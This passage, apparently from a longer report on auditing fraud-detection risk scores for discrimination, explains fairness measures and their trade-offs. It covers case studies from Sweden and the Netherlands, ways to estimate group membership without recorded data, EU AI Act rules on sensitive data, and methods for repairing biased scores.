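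Random selection corrects bias in who gets checked, but not in the reviewers' verdicts. An agency can address the verdicts separately by giving the same files to a second official with names and nationalities removed, or by limiting the target to errors that payslips and bank records can prove. Dropping the random sample would leave the biased verdicts in place and bring back the biased selection. It would also make it hard for critics to show that a score flags a group more often than the group's error rate justifies.

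Amnesty's deeper objection to profiling is that a pattern among similar people is not evidence about what one person did. Better data can't resolve this objection, because it applies even when the base rate is measured perfectly. A government that accepts it can still choose whom to investigate at random, as the Dutch state commission recommended, but it would not use the results to train a score.

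## Measuring whether flags fall unequally

An agency can use random checks to learn how common errors are in each group, but it still has to decide which measures to compare. In the invented table from the first section, precision is 40% in both groups, yet group B's flag rate is 2.4 times group A's, and its false positive rate is about 2.5 times group A's.

### Why the measures conflict

One equation connects these figures. In a group with base rate b and true positive rate t, the share of claimants who are real cases with a flag is b × t. If precision is p, each right flag comes with (1 − p)/p wrong ones, or 1.5 when precision is 40%. Wrong flags can only go to claimants with nothing wrong, whose share of the group is 1 − b, so:

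false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p × t

For group A, with a base rate of 5%, this gives 0.053 × 1.5 × 0.40 = 3.2%. For group B, with a base rate of 10%, it gives 0.111 × 1.5 × 0.48 = 8.0%. The precision factor is the same for both groups, but group B's base rate factor is 2.1 times as large and its true positive rate is 1.2 times as large. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in base rates, and the rest comes from the score flagging a larger share of group B's real cases.

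The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) to analyse a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica found that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants than white defendants as future criminals. Lighthouse Reports recounts that the company behind COMPAS rejected that measure of bias. Chouldechova proved that two groups with different base rates and equal precision can't have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The only useful exception is a score that never flags anyone wrongly.

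Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), for scores before anyone applies a cutoff. They considered three conditions. Scores should be *calibrated* in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are real cases. Real cases should have the same average score in both groups (x), and so should people with nothing wrong (y). If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

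b = b × x + (1 − b) × y, so y/(1 − x) = b/(1 − b)

If x and y are the same in both groups, so is the left side of the second equation. But the right side differs between the groups whenever their base rates differ. In that case, all three conditions can hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction.

These results leave a good deal possible. An agency can equalise any two of precision, true positive rate and false positive rate, if its score is good enough. These are the options for group B if group A's flags stay as they are:

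| Flags in group B | Number of flags | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | 120 | 40% | 48% | 8.0% |
| Same precision and true positive rate as A | 100 | 40% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Same precision and false positive rate as A | 47 | 40% | 19% | 3.2% |
| Same true and false positive rates as A | 68 | 58% | 40% | 3.2% |

Some of these would be odd choices. If the agency cut group B's flags from 120 to 47 by raising the cutoff, precision would normally rise. To keep precision at 40%, the agency would have to leave some of its strongest cases unflagged.

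Under the theorems, small differences in base rates force only small gaps, and if the base rates are equal, all the measures can be equal at once. The theorems therefore don't show that any particular disparity is unavoidable, and an agency that blames a disparity on base rates needs evidence that the rates differ between groups.

### The four-fifths rule with rare flags

Since 1978, US employment regulators have used a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact in hiring. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule was written for a desirable outcome, getting a job. Being flagged by a fraud score is undesirable, so an agency applying the rule can compare either the rates at which groups are flagged or the rates at which they are not.

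The result depends on whether the four-fifths rule is applied to the share of people flagged or the share not flagged. Group B's flag rate is 2.4 times group A's, far above the corresponding limit of 1.25. But 88% of group B and 95% of group A go unflagged, a ratio of about 0.93, which is well above the rule's minimum of 0.8.

Almost any fraud score would pass on the second comparison. If an agency flags no more than 20% of any group, at least 80% of every group goes unflagged, so no group's unflagged rate can fall below four-fifths of another's. The agency could flag 20% of group B and nobody in group A and still pass. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the rule as a maximum difference of 20 percentage points, which is just as lenient when flags are rare. The 7-point gap in the example would pass.

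A ratio of flag rates can make a tiny gap look dramatic, though. If a system flags two people per 1,000 in one group and one per 1,000 in another, the first rate is double the second, but the gap is only one person per 1,000. An agency should report both the ratio and the gap. A later section covers how much weight courts give to each.

### Chance, and testing many subgroups

Three flags among 25 people is a flag rate of 12%, the same as group B's, so a fixed limit treats it the same as 120 flags among 1,000 people. If the true rate were 5%, a group of 25 would still have three or more flags about 13% of the time, but a group of 1,000 would almost never have 120 or more.

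Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a test of whether chance could explain the difference in flag rates. If the group and the people outside it each include at least 30 flagged and 30 unflagged people, the auditor uses the standard large-sample formula. Otherwise the auditor simulates many pairs of flag rates that fit the data and checks whether the middle 95% of the differences includes zero.

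Some groups are too small for any test to show a difference. If 30% of the population gets a bad outcome, at least six members of a group of ten must get it before the difference is significant. If 90% of people get the same outcome, a group needs at least 35 members for a significant difference, even if all of them get it. So an agency that flags 10% of people can't show that it flags a group of 30 too rarely, even if it flags none of them.

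The small-sample version has a weakness when flags are rare. By default, it starts by assuming that every flag rate is equally likely, which is much like adding one flagged and one unflagged person to each group. A group of ten with no flags then has an estimated flag rate of about 8%. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor can start from past results instead. That is probably wiser for fraud scores.

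Large groups cause the opposite problem. With a million people in each, the difference between flag rates of 5.0% and 5.1% is statistically significant, though few people would call it unfair. One solution is to test whether the disparity exceeds a tolerated amount, such as one percentage point. An older method multiplies each disparity by the group's share of the population, but this makes even severe disparities in small minorities look unimportant.

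Testing many subgroups creates false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 subgroups at the 5% level and none has a real disparity, about five will look significant anyway. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, offer a method that limits the share of false alarms among the subgroups it picks out. For each subgroup, the auditor calculates how much reweighting of the records would bring the disparity down to the tolerated level. The more reweighting this takes, the smaller the p-value, meaning the probability of so large a disparity if the true one were only at that level. The auditor then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

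1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most (k/m) × α, where α is the acceptable average share of false alarms.
3. Report the first k subgroups.

Suppose an auditor tests ten subgroups with α at 5%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.041. All five are below 0.05, but only the first three are below their respective limits of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. If the other five p-values are above 0.05, the auditor reports three subgroups instead of five.

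The guarantee holds for large samples and for subgroups that don't overlap. It doesn't cover testing women, people under 25 and women under 25 together, though auditors usually want those comparisons. In simulations with only two groups, false alarms stayed below 5%.

Tang and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS, where it picked out Black men under 25 because high scores were correct more often for them than for white defendants. This is a difference in precision, so it doesn't show that COMPAS gave too many of these men high scores. The paper's summary calls it a higher "positive prediction rate", which could be mistaken for a flag rate.

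### Comparing hit rates

Many agencies know the outcome only for people they investigated. They can still compare hit rates, the share of investigations that find wrongdoing, across groups. An agency's hit rate equals its precision if it investigates everyone it flags. If investigators act on weaker evidence against one group, they should find wrongdoing less often when they investigate its members.

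*Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office (Riksrevisionen), cites a study of this kind. Authorities closed about 30% of drug investigations into suspects whose mothers were born in Africa or south-west Asia on the grounds that no crime had occurred, compared with about 15% for suspects whose mothers were born in a Nordic country. This suggests that the police acted on weaker suspicion against the first group.

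The inference can fail, because a hit rate averages over everyone investigated, including people whose guilt was fairly obvious. Suppose an agency knows each person's risk exactly and flags 100 people in each group:

| | Flagged people with lower risk | Flagged people with 60% risk | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, cutoff at 20% risk | 50 at 20% | 50 | 40% |
| Group B, same cutoff | 90 at 20% | 10 | 24% |
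| Group B, cutoff at 10% risk | 40 at 10% | 60 | 40% |

When the agency uses the same cutoff for both groups, group B's hit rate is much lower, so the test wrongly indicates that the agency held group B to a harsher standard. The test misses a harsher standard when the agency uses a lower cutoff for group B, because the hit rates match even though the agency flags that group's members on weaker evidence.

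An agency with a numerical score can get a better test by comparing only people who scored just above the cutoff. If those in group B have fewer errors, the score overstates their risk. Few people score so close to the cutoff, so the comparison may take years of data. The comparison also depends on fair verdicts. A hit-rate test on DUO's figures would suggest that officials were too reluctant to visit students with a non-European background, even though they selected these students six times as often as students of Dutch origin.

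### The dispute over Sweden's parental benefit

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, pays a benefit to parents who stay home with sick children, and it used a machine learning model to choose which claims to investigate. In 2018 the state inspectorate for social insurance, ISF, concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency called the analysis flawed, according to Amnesty International, and questioned whether the inspectorate's tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment".

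Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* later obtained the inspectorate's data, which the agency had refused to release. They covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, of whom the agency had chosen 1,047 at random and the model had selected 5,082. The journalists used the random sample to estimate the make-up and error rates of all 977,730 applicants. These are the ratios they found:

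| Comparison | Flag rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background compared with Swedish | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree compared with a degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median compared with above | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The case about women is the strongest. In the random sample, they made no more mistakes than men, so the agency cannot use the impossibility theorems to justify flagging them more often. Flags on women were also slightly less reliable. The sample was small (roughly 590 women and 460 men). If about a fifth of each group had made mistakes, women's true mistake rate could be up to about 1.3 times men's because of sampling error, but this is still smaller than the ratio of women's flag rate to men's.

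The measures conflict for the other three groups. The model flagged people with a foreign background far more often, including when they had made no mistake, but its flags on them were also right more often. Judged on precision alone, the model would seem too lenient with them.

The inspectorate compared each group's share of the mistakes found in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. This amounts to comparing true positive rates, because a group's share is larger among the mistakes the model found only if the model catches a larger part of that group's mistakes than of other people's. Lighthouse Reports also compared each group's share of mistakes in the random sample with its share of all flags. All four disadvantaged groups had a larger share of the mistakes the model found, and of all flags, than of the mistakes in the random sample.

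The agency later designed a procedure of its own:

1. Compare the group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points.
2. If it fails, compare its share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found among them. It fails again if these differ by more than 10 points.
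3. If it fails both, the legal department decides whether the agency may use the model anyway.

The first comparison is a loose test of flag rates, because a group fails only if its share of those selected is at most half or at least double its share of the random sample. Men were 44% of that sample, so their share of those selected could fall to just over 22%, with about 3.5 times as many women selected as men, and they would still pass. A group flagged at 2.5 times everyone else's rate would fail only if it made up less than about a sixth of applicants, because a larger group's share wouldn't double. When the journalists ran the 2017 data through the procedure, only people with higher education failed the first comparison, because their share had halved. All the groups passed the second.

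The second comparison tests precision. Like the first, it doesn't use the false positive rate, and it is even weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the people selected, it can't fail for having too few right flags, even if every flag on it is wrong, because its share can drop by at most 10 points. In the invented table, group B makes up 10% of claimants and 21% of flags, so it fails the first comparison. It also accounts for 21% of right flags, so it passes the second, and the agency would change nothing.

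The inspectorate therefore measured whether people who made mistakes were equally likely to get caught, while the agency measured whether flags were about equally reliable. They also disagreed about whether a flag does any harm. Anders Viseth, who oversees the agency's algorithm, argued that an investigation is no disadvantage because a person always makes the final decision. Lighthouse Reports (2024) replied that investigations delay payments, and described parents left without money for basic needs. The agency did not dispute the journalists' findings, and it never explained why it needed an equal treatment procedure if an investigation disadvantages nobody.

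The journalists' analysis was limited to data from 2017, and each characteristic came in a separate file, so nobody could check women with a foreign background as a group. The flags were also rare. On the journalists' assumptions, the model selected about 0.6% of women and 0.4% of men, so a four-fifths test comparing the shares of women and men not flagged would have given a ratio of 0.998.

No authority settled the dispute. The data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model about a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency said it had stopped to assess the model against the EU's new AI rules.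 It had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now report absences directly.

Riksrevisionen reports that Försäkringskassan now screens its risk profiles in advance for variables that could lead to discrimination. This is useful, but it doesn't measure how often each group is flagged. The auditors examined seven Swedish agencies and found that only the police had used statistics on outcomes to look for ethnic discrimination. Several agencies were unsure what the data protection rules allowed, which the next section discusses.

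### Which measure suits a burden

If a flag means delay or a home visit, there is a good case for starting with flag rates, because everyone flagged bears the burden, including people who did make a mistake, and reviewers' verdicts can't distort the count. But equal flag rates can be hard to defend when base rates differ. If the agency in the invented example flagged 5% of both groups at 40% precision, it would catch 40% of the real cases in group A but only 20% in group B.

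The argument for using the false positive rate is that people flagged despite doing nothing wrong have the strongest complaint. Amsterdam made them its main concern when it designed a welfare score, as a later section describes. Measuring the rate requires a random sample, because the agency has to know how many unflagged people made no mistake. The rate also depends on who else is in the group. If 900 more honest claimants whose records never attract a flag joined group B, its false positive rate would halve to 4%, although the same 72 honest people would still be flagged.

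Agencies often prefer precision, which matters because low precision in one group means investigating its members on weak evidence. But precision does not measure how investigations are distributed, so equal precision is a poor answer to a complaint that one group gets most of them. The inspectorate's measure addresses another concern, that people who break the same rule should be equally likely to get caught. Among people who had made mistakes, the Swedish model was more likely to miss men and those with higher incomes.

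For a benefit agency whose investigations delay payments, the false positive rate for each group is probably the best main measure, reported with the number of people affected. The agency can then use precision near the cutoff to check whether it flags every group on equally strong evidence, and base rates from random checks to see how much of the gap in false positive rates it could avoid.

All of these measures except the flag rate depend on what the agency counts as wrongdoing. For its fraud estimates, Försäkringskassan treated any application with at least two wrongly paid days as fraud, without checking intent. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%.

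## Auditing when group membership is not recorded

The Swedish agencies had some reason to be unsure, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so a European agency can usually check whether it flags women more often than men, but it may have no data for the same check on ethnic groups. In the US, the law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally bars them from asking applicants about it, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. The exception is mortgages, where lenders have to ask.

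An organisation can invite people to volunteer their group membership, but few may do so. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn has survey answers on race for about 6% of its US members. The members who answered may differ from those who didn't.

### Estimating race from surname and address

The usual US method combines two facts from the census: the racial make-up of people with a given surname, and the share of each racial group that lives in a given area. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

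P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black. One of them lives in an area that is home to 4 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 100,000 of everyone else. The probability that this person is Black is:

(0.4 × 4) ÷ (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.6 ÷ 2.2 = 73%

If the area's two figures were swapped, the same surname would give a 14% probability that the person is Black. A newer version of the method also uses first names. With the original area figures, if the person's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the estimate rises from 73% to 89%.

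The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is often false, because relatives share surnames and tend to live near each other. The method also gives uncertain estimates for many people. In the US tax audit study, the estimated probability of being Black was 90% or more for 4.4% of taxpayers, 10% or less for 77%, and in between for nearly a fifth.

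Xin and colleagues tested what happens when an auditor puts everyone in their most likely group and then compares the groups. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, and assigned each one the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and sex. The estimated race matched the voter's own answer 81% of the time, but the method labelled 32% of Black voters as white, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were white.

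| Monthly premium compared with white voters | Voters' own answers | Effect of mislabelling alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

The middle column shows what the auditor would find if the labelling errors were otherwise unrelated to premiums. People labelled Black would pay on average only $2.08 more than voters who are actually white, because many of those labelled Black are white themselves. People labelled white would pay $0.37 more than actual white voters, because many of them are Black. The auditor would therefore find a gap of $1.71, over a third less than the true gap.

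The auditor would find a gap of $3.42, which is 29% too high. The errors are correlated with premiums because both depend on the address. The method tends to label people in mostly Black areas as Black whatever their race, and premiums in those areas were higher. Adjusting for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment reduced the true gap to $1.74 and the estimated gap to $2.27, so the estimate was still about 31% too high.

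These premiums were averages for a standard driver and varied only with postcode, age and sex, so errors related to address mattered more than they would for a score based mainly on a person's own record. Other auditors can't apply the 29% as a correction, and the results for Hispanic and Asian voters were too low rather than too high. But many risk scores use postcode or something close to it, and their auditors would face the same problem without knowing whether their results were too high or too low. US regulators have used such estimates in cases against car lenders since 2013, and Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers allow for them. Xin and colleagues recommend treating the results as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

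### Calculating a range instead of one figure

In the tax audit study, Elzayn and colleagues didn't put anyone in a category. They kept each taxpayer's estimated probability of being Black and used it to calculate the gap in audit rates in two ways:

- **Weighted average.** A taxpayer with a probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This gives the right answer if the IRS audits Black and non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability equally often. If it audits the Black ones more, the result is too low.
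- **Straight line.** The researchers fit a line to audit rates at different probabilities and read off the difference between 0% and 100%. This gives the right answer if, within each race, audit rates don't vary with the estimated probability. If people with typically Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits than others of their own race, the result is too high.

If the estimates err in these directions, the true gap is somewhere between them. In this invented example, the auditor can see only the bottom row:

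| | Estimated probability of 80% | Estimated probability of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 40 of 800 audited | 8 of 200 audited |
| Other taxpayers | 6 of 200 audited | 16 of 800 audited |
| Everyone | 46 of 1,000 audited | 24 of 1,000 audited |

The true rates are 4.8% for Black taxpayers and 2.2% for others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. The weighted average puts the gap at 1.3 points. The line rises by 2.2 points as the probability that a taxpayer is Black rises from 20% to 80%, which implies a gap of 3.7 points over the full range from 0% to 100%.

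The method fails if only one of the two associations is positive, because both estimates are then wrong in the same direction. Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both to be positive. For example, lower marriage rates among Black taxpayers could lead to more audits over claims for children, even among people with the same estimated probability of being Black. They matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voters who had stated their race, and found that both associations were positive. The resulting range for the gap in audit rates was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points.

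The check didn't work for every group. Among taxpayers who didn't claim the earned income tax credit, the researchers couldn't confirm the second association, and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly above the supposed upper limit. North Carolina may also differ from the rest of the country, although tests in six other states gave similar results.

An earlier method makes no assumption about either association. On the tax data, its range was so wide that it couldn't show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. The narrower range is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the assumptions, and an auditor can't get that evidence without knowing the actual race of at least some people.

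### Getting totals from a statistics office

An agency may not need to estimate group membership if another public body already has the data. For DUO, Statistics Netherlands matched the records in a secure environment and released only totals. It rounded every count to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*).

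Rounding hardly affects the flag rates of large groups but can make those of small groups imprecise. If the office reports that 20 of 100 students were flagged, the true figures could range from 15 of 104 to 24 of 95, or 14% to 25%. An auditor who has only totals also can't look into individual cases. The office's categories may not be the ones that matter, either. A Dutch-born student whose grandparents came from Morocco counted as Dutch if both parents were born in the Netherlands, though an official who saw the student's surname might have assumed the student was of Moroccan origin.

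These drawbacks are modest. In countries with a population register, this is probably the best available method, because it uses real data and the agency never learns anyone's background.

### Computing on encrypted data

Two parties can also combine their data without showing it to each other. Osoba and colleagues describe a system that LinkedIn uses to check whether its ranking algorithms treat racial groups equally. One team holds estimates of members' race, and the product team holds the algorithm's scores and outcomes. The calculation works roughly like this:

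1. The first team estimates race probabilities from surnames and addresses, then adds the survey answers. It replaces about 5% of the answers at random, so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said.
2. Each team encrypts the member numbers with its own key, then encrypts the other team's encrypted numbers as well. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so the teams can match their records without reading the numbers. They then delete the numbers.
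3. The product team encrypts a value for each member, such as 1 for a wrong flag and 0 for anything else. The encryption lets the first team add these values and multiply them by known numbers without being able to read them.
4. The first team multiplies each encrypted value by the member's race probabilities and adds up the results for each group.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals and calculates the rate for each group.

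The system includes a measure of wrong flags:

wrong-flag rate for group j = Σ (probability of being in j × wrong flag) ÷ Σ (probability of being in j)

Osoba and colleagues call this a false positive rate, but it divides by everyone in the group instead of only the people with nothing wrong. For the invented benefit agency in the first section, this measure would be 3.0% for group A and 7.2% for group B, compared with false positive rates of 3.2% and 8.0%, so it slightly understates the gap when base rates differ.

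LinkedIn has published results for two ranking systems, using other measures, and found no statistically significant disparity in either. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because the company counts a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. When the two estimates are equally precise, the difference has to be about 1.4 times as large as a standard test would require. The calculation also uses the tax study's weighted average, which can understate a gap. Encryption protects the race estimates but doesn't make them more accurate.

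The tests left out members outside the US and in some US states with stricter privacy laws. In one test, every group's results were less than 80% of the figure for the full test data, which suggests that the members who remained were not typical. The system limits what any one team can see, but both teams belong to LinkedIn, so members still have to trust the company to run it as described.

### Looking for unequal treatment without group data

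The last method uses no information about protected groups. An algorithm searches for clusters of similar people with unusually high or low flag rates, and a person then considers who is in them. Holstege and colleagues tried this on DUO's points table with an improved version of *hierarchical bias-aware clustering*:

1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the outcome varies most. If the outcome is a yes-or-no flag, this is the cluster with a flag rate closest to 50%.
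3. Split it into two clusters of people with similar characteristics. For variables with categories, each half has a typical profile, made up of the most common value of each variable, and each person joins the profile with fewer mismatches.
4. Keep the split if both halves are above a minimum size. (Formally, one half must also have a flag rate at least as high as the whole, but this is always true.)
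5. Repeat until no cluster can be split further.

The researchers applied this to 214,599 students from 2014, using only the three variables in the points table: education, age and distance from the parents' home. They counted a student as high risk if the score was in the top two bands. The algorithm produced three clusters:

| | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
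|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1: university students, mostly far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Cluster 2: mainly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Cluster 3: more vocational students, closer to home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

An algorithm that searches for differences will find some even in random data. Holstege and colleagues therefore used 80% of the students to form the clusters and tested the differences on the other 20%. In that 20%, 49% of cluster 3 was high risk, compared with 14% of everyone else. They also applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With three clusters and an overall limit of 5%, each p-value had to be below about 1.7%, and all three were well below it. In simulations with no real differences, the two precautions kept false alarms to 5% or less, though they also made real differences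 harder to detect.

DUO's points table calculated the score from the same three variables that defined the clusters, so the clusters were almost bound to have different scores, and chance was never a likely explanation. Anyone could have seen the pattern in the table itself. The researchers found a similar problem with trained models in simulations. Even when a model learned from outcomes unrelated to people's characteristics, its predictions often differed significantly between clusters. To rule this out, they suggest comparing the result with those obtained after shuffling the outcomes.

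The researchers estimated the link with migration background separately, after the clustering, using the statistics office's totals for each combination of education, age and distance. Without those totals, they would have known only that the score disadvantaged vocational students who lived near their parents. Someone would still have had to suspect that this group corresponded to an ethnic minority and find data to check.

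A cluster like this doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, as Holstege and colleagues acknowledge. An estimated 59% of the students in cluster 3 did not have a non-European background, and the analysis doesn't show whether their high scores were wrong. It also measures the disparity poorly, because broad clusters average out the differences within them. The three clusters' figures imply that the score rated students with a non-European background high risk about 1.5 times as often as others, whereas the direct count gave a ratio of about 2.0 compared with students of Dutch origin.

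Finding no suspicious cluster would prove even less. The researchers required at least 5,000 students per cluster, so a smaller minority could not have formed its own cluster. They also left out 34,050 students with no score, many of whom had themselves migrated. The method is more useful for a model with hundreds of variables, where nobody can see the pattern by reading the rules, but auditors can only use it to decide what to investigate.

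### Whether to collect the data after all

Recording benefit claimants' ethnicity would be simpler but dangerous, because the records could leak or a later government could use them to decide whom to investigate. Osoba and colleagues point out that such harms fall hardest on the people the audit is meant to protect, and grow with how much data an organisation holds and how long it keeps it.

Those who favor collecting the data reply that without measurement, the bias goes undetected. DUO's case supports them, since its score ran for a decade without using migration background and still produced a large disparity. Auditors can also reduce the risks, because they need data on only a sample of people, not a permanent record of everyone, and the staff who choose whom to investigate never need to see it. This seems the stronger argument where flags have serious consequences and no statistics office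 can supply totals. It is weaker where totals are available, because collecting the data again would add risk for little benefit.

EU law now takes a similar position. The AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to look for bias, under a provision that van Bekkum (2024) examines in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, extended this permission. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, if the bias could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives risk scores for permit applications as an example of where such bias can arise.

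The use of sensitive data must be "strictly necessary", and the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
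- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The European Commission proposed the looser standard of "necessary". Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended the stricter standard in January.

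Some of the conditions may make audits harder. The ban on access by other parties could prevent an agency from giving the data to an independent auditor, who might be more trusted than the agency. An agency that can get totals from a statistics office may also struggle to show that it needs to collect its own ethnicity data.

The wider permission does not require anyone to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to, but the amendments postponed that duty to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Because the exception applies only to AI systems, it may not cover a points table that officials wrote by hand, like DUO's.

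## Changing the variables, weights and cutoffs

An agency that has found a disparity can try to repair the scoring rule by changing the variables, the training cases, the way a model learns its weights, or the cutoff. Nearly all these repairs use group membership while the agency is building or checking the rule, and some also require it each time the rule scores somebody. None of them changes the target, although doing so can have a larger effect, as the US tax audits show.

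### Dropping or coarsening a variable

The simplest repair is to delete a variable and retrain the model. The agency then needs no information about anyone's group when it scores them. But the model loses whatever the variable added to its predictions, and correlated variables often bring back the disparity, as Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) gives an example from 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression without any sensitive variables still gave a marginalised group favourable decisions at only 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. A neural network predicted defaults better, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58.

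Coarsening keeps a variable but records it less precisely. In DUO's points table, students aged 21 or 22 got 75 points if they lived 1–2 km from their parents, 65 at 2–5 km and 55 at 5–10 km. If DUO had merged these bands and given everyone in them 65 points, a university student 1.5 km from home would have dropped from 60 points to 52, out of the high-risk range. But a student in higher professional education 8 km from home would have risen from 55 to 65, into the high-risk range, and students in lower vocational education would have stayed high risk at all these distances. Because coarsening can raise some people's scores and lower others, an agency has to recount the flags afterwards.

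### Removing the part that predicts the group

An agency can also keep a variable but remove the part of its weight that comes from standing in for group membership. To do this, it includes group membership as a variable during training, so that the other variables' weights no longer include its effect. When it scores people, it gives everyone the same value for group membership, such as the population average.

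In the first of the two invented towns, where group B makes more errors wherever its members live, the model would learn:

chance of an error = 10% + 10% × (member of B) + 0% × (lives in the north)

Group B makes up 35% of claimants, so everyone gets a score of 13.5% and postcode no longer matters. The agency pays for this in accuracy. Checks on northern claims used to find errors 16% of the time, and random checks would find them 13.5% of the time. In the second town, where the north has more errors in both groups, the model would learn:

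chance of an error = 11% + 0% × (member of B) + 5% × (lives in the north)

The repair removes proxies in the Federal Reserve's narrow sense, but it doesn't reduce a disparity that comes from variables with predictive value of their own. If postcode is such a variable, its weight and the gap in flag rates stay the same.

A cruder version subtracts each group's average from the variable itself. If members of group B have moved house three times on average and members of group A once, someone in B with four moves and someone in A with two both count as one move above their group's average. This equalises the averages, but the agency has to know each person's group to calculate the score.

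Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tried a more elaborate method on an Austrian score for jobseekers. Austria's public employment service had piloted the score in 2018 to predict who would find work soon. It planned to give people with high scores less help, so a high score was bad for anyone who needed help. The method replaces each person's record with a measure of how closely it resembles a few typical profiles, in this case five. Training chooses the profiles that minimise:

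0.1 × information lost + 1 × prediction error + 2 × fairness term

The fairness term penalises profiles that reveal a person's sex. Once the profiles are ready, the agency can convert every record in the same way without knowing anyone's sex.

### Reweighting the training cases

Reweighting leaves the variables alone and makes some training cases count for more than others. Each case gets this weight:

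weight = (share of the group × share of the outcome) ÷ share of cases with both

Achterhold and colleagues calculated these weights for young jobseekers in Vienna. "Found work" means at least 90 days of employment in the seven months after registering.

| | Actual share of cases | Share if sex made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who found work | 16.2% | 13.7% | 0.846 |
| Women who did not | 24.1% | 26.6% | 1.104 |
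| Men who found work | 17.7% | 20.3% | 1.147 |
| Men who did not | 42.0% | 39.4% | 0.938 |

About 40% of the women and 30% of the men had found work. After weighting, the figure is 34% for both, so a model trained on these cases is less likely to rely on variables that merely distinguish women from men. Weighting requires group membership only during training.

Reweighting can correct the data or distort it, depending on why the groups' records differ. If investigators found fault with one group too readily, reweighting offsets their bias. If that group really does make more errors, the model learns a false base rate and will underestimate the group's risk.

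### Adding a fairness penalty

A scoring model can also learn its weights with a penalty like FairOD's. Training then minimises a sum:

prediction error + λ × |covariance between group membership and score|

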